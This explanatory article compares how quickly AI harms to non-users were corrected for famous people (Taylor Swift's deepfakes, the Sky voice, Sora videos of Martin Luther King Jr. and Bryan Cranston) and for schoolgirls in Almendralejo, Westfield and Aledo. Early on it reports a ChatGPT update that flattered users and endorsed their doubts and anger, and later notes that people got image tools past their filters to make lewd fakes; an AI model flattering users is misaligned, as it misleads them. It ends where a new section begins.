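# Famous and ordinary victims: how fast AI harms to non-users get corrected

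## What does correction mean for someone who never used the AI system?

AI systems sometimes harm people who have never used them. A user is either a system's customer, such as someone who types questions into OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, or its operator, such as a shop that runs a chatbot on its website. A non-user is someone the system harms who is neither. The clearest examples are women and girls whose photographs other people have turned into fake nudes, including the singer Taylor Swift and a group of schoolgirls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. None of them could correct the harm the way a customer would. Whether the famous victims got help sooner, and why, matters for how companies should release AI.

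An unhappy user can rate an answer, write to the company or cancel. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the US military. Farrant (2026) reported in Euronews the organisers' claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure that includes people who only shared a message. Complaints can also work fast. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) says OpenAI noticed the fault because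 so many users posted about it.

A non-user has no account to cancel and no answer to rate. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) includes a checklist for people who build feedback forms. One item is whether users can tell what the company will receive with their complaint, such as the entire chat. A girl whose classmate made a fake nude of her has no chat to send. The classmate has it, and any rating he leaves will be good because the app did what he asked.

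The share of AI's victims who are non-users depends on which incidents are counted. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system, and the most frequent cause was malicious use, which appeared 198 times. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which draws on a public database covering all kinds of AI, reports a more even split. Incidents harmed members of the public in 39% of cases and users in 35%, with some cases counted under both. Neither study measures how often such harm happens. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and easily understood subjects, such as deepfakes, may be over-reported in collections like theirs.

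### Who makes a fake nude, who hosts it and who is hurt

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has generated or altered with AI so that it seems real. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), defines a nudify app as a tool, website or bot that uses AI to remove the clothing from photographs of real people. The software replaces the clothed part of the photograph with an invented body and can leave the face and background unchanged. The result is one form of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images, real or fake, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown.

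Making a deepfake nude takes hardly any skill. CBS News reporters tried 70 photo-editing apps from the Apple and Google stores on artificial pictures of clothed adults, and 19 produced nudity or explicit sexual content, one of them in under 30 seconds (*AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk*). ISD found tools that charge as little as $1 an image. Around 2015, the early technology needed hundreds or thousands of photographs of the target, so in practice only famous people were at risk (Mint, *AI supercharges deepfake nudes*), but now one photograph is enough.

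Several parties are involved in each picture. The maker is the user, who often knows the target. El Diario NY's *Apps que “desnudan” fotos con IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,314 American teenagers by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which almost one in five had created sexual AI images or knew someone who had. About two thirds of those teenagers said the images showed friends, former partners or schoolmates. CBS News reported Common Sense Media's finding as one in five teenagers admitting they had made such images themselves, which is a much stronger claim. A vendor supplies the app and may have built it on a model that another developer gave away. App stores and web hosts distribute the app, and social networks, forums and messaging services carry the finished picture. ISD counted 181 nudify websites with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month, many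 of them run by a smaller number of connected operators.

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) calls the person in the photograph the image subject, to distinguish her from the app's customer. Nobody has a firm count of image subjects. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates from household surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, reported by Mint, a third said that someone had made and shared a nude image of them without permission. That is far above UNICEF's rate, which reaches one child in 25 in some countries. The two surveys measured different things in different places, so it is safest to conclude only that the number is large and uncertain.

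Most of these people are not famous, though the size of the majority is hard to determine. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual fakes from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days and found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier work. Part of that increase comes from the choice of site, because an important earlier study examined a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets, while the 4chan board takes requests for anyone. The percentage also counts pictures and videos, not people. Their definition of a celebrity is still useful: a public figure with substantial visibility and influence, including any online influencer with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform.

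### Four remedies and four clocks

"Correction" can mean any of these:

- a takedown, when a platform removes a particular image, post or account;
- a source fix, when somebody changes the tool, or closes it, so that it stops producing the harm;
- a sanction, when a court, regulator or other authority imposes a penalty or damages for harm already done;
- a rule change, when a legislature passes a law, or a platform adopts a policy, that applies to later cases.

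Time to correction is the number of days from the first report of a harm to one of these remedies. The number means little unless we know which remedy it refers to, because it can vary widely between remedies, as an invented case shows.

Nora is fifteen and lives in the United States. On Monday a boy in her class runs a holiday photograph of her through a nudify app, posts the result on a social network and shares it in a group chat. A friend tells her on Tuesday, and she reports the post within the hour. The platform removes it on Wednesday. Her time to takedown is one day, which is quick but realistic because in May 2026 the US government began enforcing the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image once the victim notifies them. But the picture is still in the group chat and on the phones of people who saved it. Victims and their families said in a Mint story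 that the Act misses these saved copies and some kinds of group chat.

Meanwhile the app still works. Six weeks later a journalist asks the app store about it, and the store drops the listing. The boy can still make pictures with the copy on his phone, so the removal is not a source fix. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), from the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, reports that apps kept working on the nonprofit's test phones after the stores had removed them. By 28 September 2026, Apple had taken down 25 of the apps in the investigation and Google six, and all of them still ran, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026).

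To fix the source, the vendor would have to make the app refuse such requests, or shut it down. A filter that blocks output about Nora by name would protect her, but people could still use the app on other girls. Even if the vendor closed, a rival could start again from the same free model, so the source may never be fixed. Cui and colleagues found an archive of models that people had adapted for making explicit images. The original hosting sites had deleted 63% of them at least once, but all of the deleted models were still available for download.

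The school and the police each open an inquiry. After seven months the boy enters a probation programme, which counts as a sanction on the maker. The vendor, in another country, faces no sanction, so anyone who quotes a time to sanction has to say who was sanctioned. Seven months may be faster than usual, since Carrie Goldberg, one of the first lawyers to take on deepfake cases, told the same reporters that they remain "underreported, under-investigated and under-prosecuted".

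The following year Nora's state bans nudify apps. The ban may spare other girls, but it applies only to what happens after it takes effect. With rule changes it is also easy to start the clock in the wrong place. Apple tightened its written rules against nudify apps in October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Three days is impressive. But the group had already published two investigations of such apps in the Apple and Google stores that year, the earlier of them based on findings from January, and counted from there the change took about nine months. (Apple's position is that its guidelines already prohibited overtly sexual content.)

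Nora had a friend who told her, but many victims never make a report, and time to correction is measured from the first report. Cui and colleagues observed that 4chan fakes of people who are not famous rarely leave the thread where they first appear, and the people in them may never learn of them. Other victims know but don't report it. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey across several countries, found that 30.9% of victims had neither told anyone nor reported what had happened. Those who did act were more likely to call the step unhelpful than helpful. Unreported cases have no time to correction, so averages leave them out. Since fakes of famous people seldom stay secret for long, the averages probably make the treatment of ordinary victims look better than it is.

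Even a victim who finds the picture may not know which system produced it. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to identify which models made the images, but had to leave out pictures in which only the clothing had changed because the detector often misclassified them as real photographs. When researchers with paid tools cannot identify the model, a fifteen-year-old is unlikely to know which company to write to.

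### Visibility and severity

Visibility is how much attention a case gets from the press, politicians or the public. Severity is how bad the harm is and how many people it affects. Li and colleagues ranked harms similarly, by how many people they affected and how much damage they could do.

Visibility and severity overlap, partly because both increase when a fake spreads widely. More people talk about it, more people see the picture, and more copies survive a takedown. ISD found that a common motive was public humiliation, and that people posted the images openly to do as much harm to the subject as they could. So when a platform acts quickly on a picture that millions have seen, it may be responding to the victim's fame or to the greater harm caused by the picture's spread, and we can't tell which from the speed alone.

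The number of people who see an image is a poor guide to the severity of the harm, though. If forty people saw Nora's picture, that would be a tiny audience for a social network, but it would be most of the people she meets in the corridor. More victims also make the harm more severe without making it much more visible. In the 4chan collection, the ten most targeted celebrities accounted for 15.7% of all the celebrity material, so each was a conspicuous case. The rest of the material was spread over far more people, all unknown, with a few items each. A thousand such victims may together suffer a graver harm than one star does, yet no single case among them would make a newspaper's front page.

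### Iterative deployment, and who reports the fault

Many AI companies release their systems in stages and repair the faults that real use reveals, which is known as iterative deployment. The argument is that laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything people will do with a system, and that if each release is only somewhat more capable than the last, its faults should be small enough to survive. The developer can then learn from them before building the next system, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this argument and counts feedback on risks among the benefits of releasing early. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), calls the strategy one of the most important things the company has figured out and promises that the company will "learn quickly and course-correct". He adds that the strategy is not meant to be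 the only one for safety and has to be accompanied by safe systems and technical research.

The argument holds only if news of each fault reaches someone who can repair it. Users of the flattering chatbot reported the fault themselves within days. But someone who uses a tool to make a fake nude has no complaint, and the person depicted may not know that the picture exists or which tool made it. Developers seldom seek out the people depicted. In a survey of AI practitioners in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% said their system affected non-users, but only 11% had involved such people in their work, compared with 58% who had involved typical end users.

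A few formal routes to correction exist. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask, under privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, to have certain personal information kept out of the chatbot's responses. This process doesn't cover a picture from another company's app. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a template for incident reports with separate boxes for the number of users and non-users affected, but somebody has to know about an incident before they can report it.

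Otherwise the news has to go through an external channel: a platform's report desk, the press, a politician, a court or a regulator. The people who staff these channels hear of more cases than they can pursue, so they may choose the most visible or the most severe. They may also choose by something that has little to do with the victim, such as whether they can reach the company behind the tool.

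## How fast were harms to famous people corrected?

Taylor Swift got help from almost every external channel within a week when fake sexual images of her spread on X (formerly Twitter) in late January 2024. Fans reported the posts, journalists linked the images to a Microsoft tool, the White House commented, X blocked searches for her name, and Microsoft changed the tool. News stories from that week disagree on some dates and numbers.

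### The Swift images, day by day

The pictures were circulating well before most people heard of them. Ben Decker, founder of the threat-intelligence firm Memetica, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches* that they came out of a campaign to make sexual images of famous women, which began on fringe platforms in 2023. One of the images that later went viral was online by 6 January. Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, traced the pictures to 4chan. According to a New York Times story in the AI Incident Database, people there were playing a sort of game to see whether they could get AI tools to produce lewd images of well-known women. The pictures then moved to the messaging service Telegram and later to X, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024).

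AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift began to spread rapidly on X on Wednesday 24 January 2024. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported that the images drew 27 million views in 19 hours. The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) reported that one post drew 45 million in about 17 hours. Agence France-Presse, in the Taipei Times (2024), and Reuters, which credited the New York Times, later put the figure at 47 million. X removed the post on Thursday 25 January, less than a day after it went up, and suspended the account that had shared it.

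The post came down quickly, but by The Verge's figures it gained an average of more than 2.6 million views an hour while it was up. X didn't need to write a new policy first because its rules already banned this kind of content. The takedown also covered only one account's post. The Verge found many copies of the pictures still up, along with a stream of new fakes, and some of the images reached Facebook.

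It is unclear why X acted when it did. Some fans told NBC New York that their mass reporting had got the images removed, and X did not answer The Verge's questions. If the fans were right, the ordinary reporting system worked because many people used it at once, which few victims can arrange.

On Friday 26 January a reporter asked the president's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the images. According to the White House transcript, she called them alarming, said that lax enforcement by platforms falls hardest on women and girls, and agreed that Congress should legislate. It took a question about Swift to prompt these comments about women in general. The technology site SiliconANGLE complained that deepfakes had become worthy of a White House briefing only now that the target was "America's sweetheart". X's safety account declared "zero tolerance" for such images that Friday.

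By Sunday afternoon, 28 January, anyone who searched X for Swift's name got an error message. The block lasted little more than a day. Reuters' *X lifts Taylor Swift searches ban after fake images spread* (2024) reports that it ended on Monday evening, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) found searches working normally on Tuesday morning. CBS News reporters could still find some of the fakes while the block was in force (*X blocks searches for "Taylor Swift" after explicit deepfakes go viral*).

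The search block doesn't fit neatly into any of the four remedies, but it is closest to a name-specific block, applied to a search engine. It didn't delete the pictures, as a takedown would, or change the tool that made them, as a source fix would. It could help only Swift, and even for her it was crude, because it also made it harder to find the real concert clips that fans had been posting to drown out the fakes.

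### Microsoft's change to Designer

Microsoft made the fix at the source. By Thursday 404 Media, a technology news site, had reported that members of a Telegram group were making sexual images of women with Designer, Microsoft's free AI image generator. Microsoft said on Friday that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. On Monday 29 January it said that it had strengthened its safety systems. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) gives the same date for the change. This was four days after the press named the tool and five days after the pictures took off on X, but 23 days after the earliest date that Decker gave for one of them.

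Microsoft did not admit that Designer had made the pictures. It said it had been unable to reproduce them and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but was tightening them "out of an abundance of caution" (Thurrott, *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*). 404 Media then checked and found that the loopholes it knew of no longer worked. Microsoft had changed its product within days because of press reports it could not confirm, which suggests that publicity accounted for much of the response.

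The change also protected celebrities other than Swift, and VentureBeat described it as a measure against explicit images of celebrities in general. It is less clear whether it protected people who are not famous, and it may not have needed to. A tool that works from written descriptions can draw Swift because its training data included many pictures of her, but if given the name of an unknown fifteen-year-old, it will draw a stranger. Making a fake of that girl requires a tool that accepts her photograph. Nudify apps do this, and Microsoft's change did not affect them.

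The correction didn't end the trouble for Swift either. Graphika observed that the people making the pictures treated each new restriction as another obstacle to get around, and in August 2025 Grok, made by a different company, xAI, produced sexual images of her. The earlier pictures prompted bills in Congress, but the only penalty in news reports from the week they spread was X's suspension of the account behind the viral post. Those reports mention no penalty from a court or regulator for the people who made and posted the pictures, or for X or Microsoft.

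### A voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson

OpenAI has twice changed a product over a famous person's likeness, and the timing of both changes is well documented. Neither case involved sexual images, so they show how a developer responds when the victim is famous but the harm is milder.

The earlier case concerned Sky, one of five voices in which ChatGPT could speak. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the dates. On 11 September 2023 Altman talked to the actor Scarlett Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, and a week later she declined. Sky and the other four voices went live on 25 September. On 10 May 2024 Altman asked her team whether she would reconsider, and three days later OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-4o, that could converse aloud much more naturally. OpenAI and her team began discussing Sky on 15 May, and OpenAI paused the voice four days later,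 on 19 May.

Press reports put the announcement on Monday 20 May. Grantham-Philips (2024) reported for the Associated Press that day that OpenAI was "working to pause" Sky and that Johansson found the voice "eerily similar" to hers. The one-day gap matters less than the 237 days Sky had already been available and the fact that the complaint which ended it came only after a launch that put ChatGPT's voices in the news.

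Whether there was anything to correct is disputed. OpenAI said that Sky's voice was another professional actress's natural voice, and that it had cast her before approaching Johansson. It apologised for communicating badly, not for copying anyone. The remedy still counts as a source fix, because OpenAI changed the product so that nobody could hear the disputed voice. But the fix was narrow, since ChatGPT kept its other voices and its ability to speak like a person. When OpenAI paused Sky, it also said that AI voices should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice, a principle that covers only celebrities.

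The actress who voiced Sky was not famous, and she may have fared worse than Johansson. OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as it used their voices, so pausing Sky could have stopped her payments, though OpenAI did not say whether it did. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supported Johansson but asked for protections "for all of us".

OpenAI dealt with a disputed resemblance between two voices in four days, although this is a much less severe harm than a fake nude. Johansson's fame may explain the speed, but the fix may also have been easy, since OpenAI could switch off one voice and still offer four others without weakening the product. Johansson also had representatives who were already in touch with the company's chief executive.

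### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston on Sora

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released the Sora app, at first by invitation only. People could use it to make realistic AI videos from a written request and share them. Users could record their own face and voice and decide whether others could use them, but this did not protect people who had died. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes fake videos of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things.

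On Monday 6 October Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop making videos of her father. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice joined her on Tuesday, according to TheWrap's *Martin Luther King Jr.’s Daughter Co-Signs Zelda Williams’ Plea*. Late on Thursday 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would no longer generate videos of him. (OpenAI's post is dated 17 October in some places, probably because of time zones, but *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), from a University of North Carolina law journal, confirms the 16th.) The block came nine days after Bernice King's plea.

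The block covered only King, although Zelda Williams had spoken up a day before his daughter. In the joint statement that UATL (2025) reproduces, OpenAI called it a pause while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Williams appealed to the public, whereas King's estate complained to the company, so even among famous families, having an organisation that can negotiate may matter more than having a well-known name. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that OpenAI also added a more general rule allowing the estates and representatives of other historical figures to ask for the same treatment, but each family still has to notice the videos and make the request.

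Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, was alive and had never agreed to appear in the app's videos. His talent agency noticed a video of him with a synthetic Michael Jackson before he did (The Nightly's *OpenAI backtracks after copyright battle with Bryan Cranston and Hollywood studios*), and he took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI and several agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The statement doesn't say when he complained, but Lee and Masunaga described the video in the Los Angeles Times on 11 October. The correction therefore took at least nine days from the first report, and no more than 20, because the app was no older than that.

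On paper, this remedy covered the most people. SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the other parties declared in their statement that "all artists, performers, and individuals" would have the right to decide whether and how Sora simulated them, and OpenAI promised to respond quickly to complaints from anyone. It also promised to take down existing videos that broke the policy, as del Barco (2025) reported for NPR. Yet the parties also said that consent had been OpenAI's rule from the start. If so, the rule had failed to protect Cranston until he, his agency and his union complained. It is unclear how well it protected people who had nobody to watch the app for them. They were less exposed to this fault, however, because Sora, like Designer, could produce a recognisable likeness of Cranston from words alone, but not of a stranger.

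OpenAI eventually gave everyone the same protection from Sora by closing it. The company announced the decision on 24 March 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown* gives 26 April as the last day of the app and 24 September as the last day of the service that let other companies build on the model. The app's last day came 201 days after Bernice King's plea. OpenAI attributed the closure to a need for focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), so the complaints should not be credited for it. The app was also losing its audience, with downloads down 45% by January according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

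### The years in which nobody helped the celebrities

For most of the history of deepfakes, fame has mainly made people targets, even though it looks like protection in these cases. According to Associated Press' *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024), a 2019 report by the firm DeepTrace Labs found that most victims of explicit deepfakes were Hollywood actors and South Korean pop singers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites that report's finding that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic, and a 2023 report by the company Home Security Heroes in which 99% of the people in pornographic deepfake videos were women. The share of celebrities was large, but counts like these probably exaggerate it because they rely on what researchers can find on the open web and would miss a picture in a class group chat.

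Taylor Swift had been a prime target since 2017, according to CJR's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024), and was among the first celebrities targeted with DeepNude, an early nudify app. She was already one of the most famous women in the world, but the White House and Microsoft responded only in January 2024, when one set of pictures became widely visible. Famous victims, like anyone else, can wait years for a response if few people see the fakes.

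MrDeepFakes was a large site where people could upload and watch deepfake pornography, mostly of celebrities, and buy and sell custom videos in its forums. It also carried fakes of people with no public presence. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, called it the "central node" of this kind of abuse in CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support*. The site opened in 2018 and ran for about seven years, even though its victims included women with money, lawyers and millions of fans.

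Mr. Deepfakes closed on 4 May 2025, and no court or regulator claimed credit. According to a notice on its homepage, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn, and the site had lost data and would not return. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* did not identify the provider. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act only days before, but CBS News could not establish a connection between the Act and the closure. If the closure protected anyone, it protected both famous and unknown women. Ajder expected the site's users to scatter to places such as Telegram, though he doubted that they would build anything as large.

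Celebrities remain popular targets on sites where people share deepfake models. One such site, Civitai, lets users post bounties, which are rewards for whoever fulfils a request. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 321 bounties there for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them for deepfakes of women. Only 24 of the 321 were openly for explicit material, but a buyer can download an innocently labelled model and use it for something else. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 25 of the site's 100 most downloaded celebrity models were of musicians and 14 were of adult film performers. It also found a sharp rise in new celebrity models in August 2024, seven months after Microsoft changed Designer. Some models on these sites appeared to show people who were not celebrities.

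Fame raises the number of attacks but seems to shorten the wait for a response once an attack becomes news. Swift has quite possibly suffered more uncorrected fakes than any schoolgirl and also had one corrected faster than any of theirs. The Swift, Sky and Sora cases make the response to celebrity fakes look better than it usually is, since they are well documented partly because somebody acted. Thousands of other celebrity fakes never led to even a statement.

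Who the vendor was fits the pattern at least as well as the victim's fame does. Microsoft and OpenAI are large American companies with press offices, reputations to protect and products they can change quickly, and they responded to famous people within days. CBS News described the owner of MrDeepFakes as unknown, and the fame of that site's victims had no visible effect for seven years. Measuring how much fame adds would require cases involving ordinary victims of a vendor that can be reached, or both famous and ordinary victims of the same tool.

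The times in the table run from the first dated complaint or public report: the spread on X for Swift (24 January 2024), the talks with OpenAI for Johansson (15 May 2024), Bernice King's plea (7 October 2025) and the newspaper story about Cranston's video (11 October 2025). MrDeepFakes has no such date, so its time runs from when the site opened.

| Case | Takedown | Source fix | Sanction | Rule change |
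|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | under 1 day for the main post; copies stayed up | 5 days, for celebrities in general | under 1 day for X's suspension of the account that posted the images; none known from a court or regulator | none by X, whose rules already banned the images |
| Johansson (Sky) | does not apply | 4 days, for one voice | none known | none |
| King (Sora) | OpenAI agreed to it after 9 days | 9 days for King alone; 201 days for everyone, when the app closed for other reasons | none known | 9 days, for estates that ask |
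| Cranston (Sora) | OpenAI promised it after at least 9 days | at least 9 days, for everyone on paper | none known | none; consent was already the rule |
| MrDeepFakes | no single date | about 7 years, for everyone on the site | none known at closure | none by the site |

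## What happened to the schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Westfield and Aledo?

In the second half of 2023, boys in Almendralejo in Spain, Westfield in New Jersey and Aledo in Texas made fake nudes of girls they knew. None of the girls was famous, and the remedies came in a different order than in Taylor Swift's case. A Spanish court punished fifteen boys within a year, but ClothOff, the app they had used, was still running in early 2026. In Texas, one family waited eight and a half months for Snapchat to remove the pictures.

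In Almendralejo, a town of 30,000 people, the boys took photographs from the social media profiles of twenty girls aged 11 to 15 in August or September 2023, according to the court judgment analysed in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025). They found ClothOff through links on Telegram and shared the resulting deepfakes in two WhatsApp groups. Euronews (2023) reported that they paid €10 for 25 images. By the time the parents heard, the pictures had also reached pornographic sites, according to The Irish Times. One mother said in Irish Legal News' *Spain* that many of the girls had kept quiet because they feared being blamed.

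The Westfield case began that summer, when a boy copied photographs of several classmates from their social media accounts. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes a lawsuit in which one of the girls alleges that he turned the photographs into explicit pictures and shared them in a Snapchat group. She also alleges that he used ClothOff, according to CBS News' *AI was used to turn a teen's photo into a nude image*. The school learned of the incident in October. Francesca Mani, then 14, was among the girls and has since campaigned under her own name.

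In Aledo, a classmate made nudes of Elliston Berry, also 14, from an innocent photograph on Instagram. She and her mother, Anna McAdams, testified about it at a Senate hearing in Dallas in the summer of 2024. They don't identify the tool in their published testimony.

### Getting the pictures removed

The Aledo pictures were on Snapchat. According to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*, McAdams said that Snapchat had answered neither her online requests nor a warrant from the sheriff's department. "If we had been Taylor Swift, they would have come down immediately," she said. Two weeks before the hearing, she met the staff of Texas Senator Ted Cruz. They got through to Snapchat, and the accounts and images came down.

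Snap disputes part of this. In late 2024, CBS News asked the company about an unnamed parent who had waited more than eight months and whose story matches McAdams's. A spokesperson said that Snap could not find her request, that it had efficient ways to report such content and that it acted quickly on reports. Both sides may be telling the truth, since a parent can easily pick the wrong form or report the wrong account. But a lost request doesn't explain what happened with the warrant, which the spokesperson's published reply doesn't mention. Police warrants to technology companies usually demand records, not deletion, so the warrant may not have required Snap to remove anything. It should still have alerted somebody at Snap to the accounts.

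McAdams herself gave the dates at a hearing that Cruz held to promote the bill that became the Take It Down Act. The committee's page has only selected testimony in favour of the bill, so it doesn't include Snap's side.

X removed the main Swift post in less than a day, although copies of the pictures stayed up, while removal from Snapchat took roughly 260 days in the Aledo case. But these are different companies, and nobody knows how quickly Snapchat would have removed a fake of Swift. The pictures also spread differently. X could hardly have overlooked a post with 45 million views, whereas Snapchat might never have noticed an account followed by teenagers from one school unless somebody reported it.

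Nobody could find the owner of MrDeepFakes, which may explain why the site lasted seven years. That can't explain the delay here, because Snap has a press office and can delete an account whenever it chooses. It did so soon after Cruz's staff called, though a senator's office has no power to order a company to delete a picture. The pictures hadn't changed in eight months, and neither had Snapchat's rules, as far as anyone has reported, so Snap most likely acted quickly because of who was asking. McAdams asked for a system in which "common people" could reach these companies without having "to know someone".

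So access describes what the family lacked better than fame does. Berry had not become better known to the public when the pictures came down, but a few people in a senator's office had learned of her. Yiota Souras, the chief legal officer of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that works with technology companies on such material, told CBS News that unresponsiveness to victims was a recurring problem across the industry. She objected in particular to a parent having to find a third party to call the company for her.

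In Westfield, the images were removed within days, if the school was right. In the week the investigation began, the principal wrote to parents that the school believed the images were gone and no longer in circulation. Dorota Mani, Francesca's mother, did not believe it. "Who printed? Who screenshotted? Who downloaded?" she asked on CBS. A school can question boys and watch them delete a picture, but it cannot search every phone in the year group, so the principal's assurance is weak evidence that the images were gone. The same limit applies in Aledo, where Berry said she would always fear the pictures might resurface from somebody's device.

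The Spanish court could go further because the authorities had the boys' phones. Nine months after the parents raised the alarm, it ordered that each phone be factory reset before it was returned, which erased any pictures still stored on it. In Sánchez Benítez's account of the judgment, the court gave no instructions to the websites that had carried the pictures.

### Punishing the boys

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, opened a file on the Almendralejo images on 20 September 2023, according to Particle News' *Spain Issues First EU Fine for AI-Generated Fake Nude Under GDPR*. Times for Almendralejo here run from that date, the earliest exact one available, although the first report came somewhat earlier. The agency acted on news reports. Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025) explains that a complaint from one of the families arrived a few days later. One mother, Miriam Al Adib,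 had publicised the case on social media. The press therefore helped these girls much as it helped Swift, at least in getting a regulator to investigate.

On 20 June 2024, 274 days after the agency opened its file, a juvenile court in the city of Badajoz found fifteen boys responsible for twenty counts of distributing child pornography and twenty of degrading treatment. It gave them a year's probation, with classes on sex, equality and the responsible use of technology. The boys had agreed to the judgment, which presumably saved time. They also had to pay legal costs. Sánchez Benítez was surprised that the judgment included nothing about compensation for the girls, and did not know whether the families had waived it or meant to claim it separately.

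The agency took far longer to issue its own penalty. It fined one boy €2,000 for spreading the pictures, and cut this to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. It made the decision around September 2025, two years after opening the file, and announced it on 6 November. Calero (2025), in *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors*, noted that Spanish media considered it Europe's first fine for this type of content. Sánchez Benítez suspects that the fine punished the boy twice for the same acts, since the court had already dealt with him.

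The families disagreed about whether this was enough. One father said destroying his daughter's mental health had "only cost them €1,200". She was 14 when the pictures circulated, and she and her parents had needed therapy. Al Adib was satisfied with the court's decision, telling The Irish Times, "We didn't want blood, just justice." She said she wanted the boys to learn rather than pay.

Fifteen boys in Almendralejo had a judgment against them within nine months, whereas no court or regulator is known to have punished anyone for the pictures of Swift. The difference had to do with who made the pictures and how old the victims were, and little to do with fame. The boys went to school with the girls, while the people who made the Swift pictures were anonymous strangers on 4chan and Telegram. Because the girls were children, the court could also use the law against child pornography, which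 in Spain covers realistic fakes. For an adult victim, the only charges available would have been the weaker one of degrading treatment or perhaps one of insult.

Westfield shows how much depends on the local authorities. Administrators told Dorota Mani that the district gave the boy accused of making the pictures a one- or two-day suspension. She went to the police, but nobody brought charges, and Francesca Mani said at the Senate hearing that the boys were still in her classes. She also said the school had treated the girls worse than the boys. Staff quietly took boys out of class for questioning but called the girls to the office by name over the loudspeaker, which let the whole school work out who was in the pictures.

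The district would not discuss discipline, citing confidentiality. It told Singer that it had immediately begun an investigation and consulted the police, and had offered group counselling to the whole year. Five months later the families were still complaining that the school had given them no official report and had not updated its policies. Dorota Mani accused the administration at a board meeting of making the incident "vanish into thin air".

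Singer contrasts this with Beverly Hills in California, where administrators learned in February 2024 that boys of about 13 had made fake nudes of classmates. They called the police and wrote to every parent in the district, and two weeks later the board expelled five pupils. The district would not confirm that these were the boys who had made the pictures. Beverly Hills and Westfield are both rich, and neither group of girls was well known. The responses differed because the people in charge had different views of what a school should do. At a school near Seattle, an assistant principal asked a detective what she had been supposed to report.

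One of the Westfield girls, who has stayed anonymous, sued a classmate and his parents. (The Manis are not involved.) Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, that she at first wanted only to find out what had happened and which pictures the boy had used. But the suit relied partly on federal child pornography laws, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people who risk prosecution under those laws refuse to answer questions. They did refuse, which made it extremely hard to get information from anybody and kept her from learning what had happened to her.

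### Looking for the owner of ClothOff

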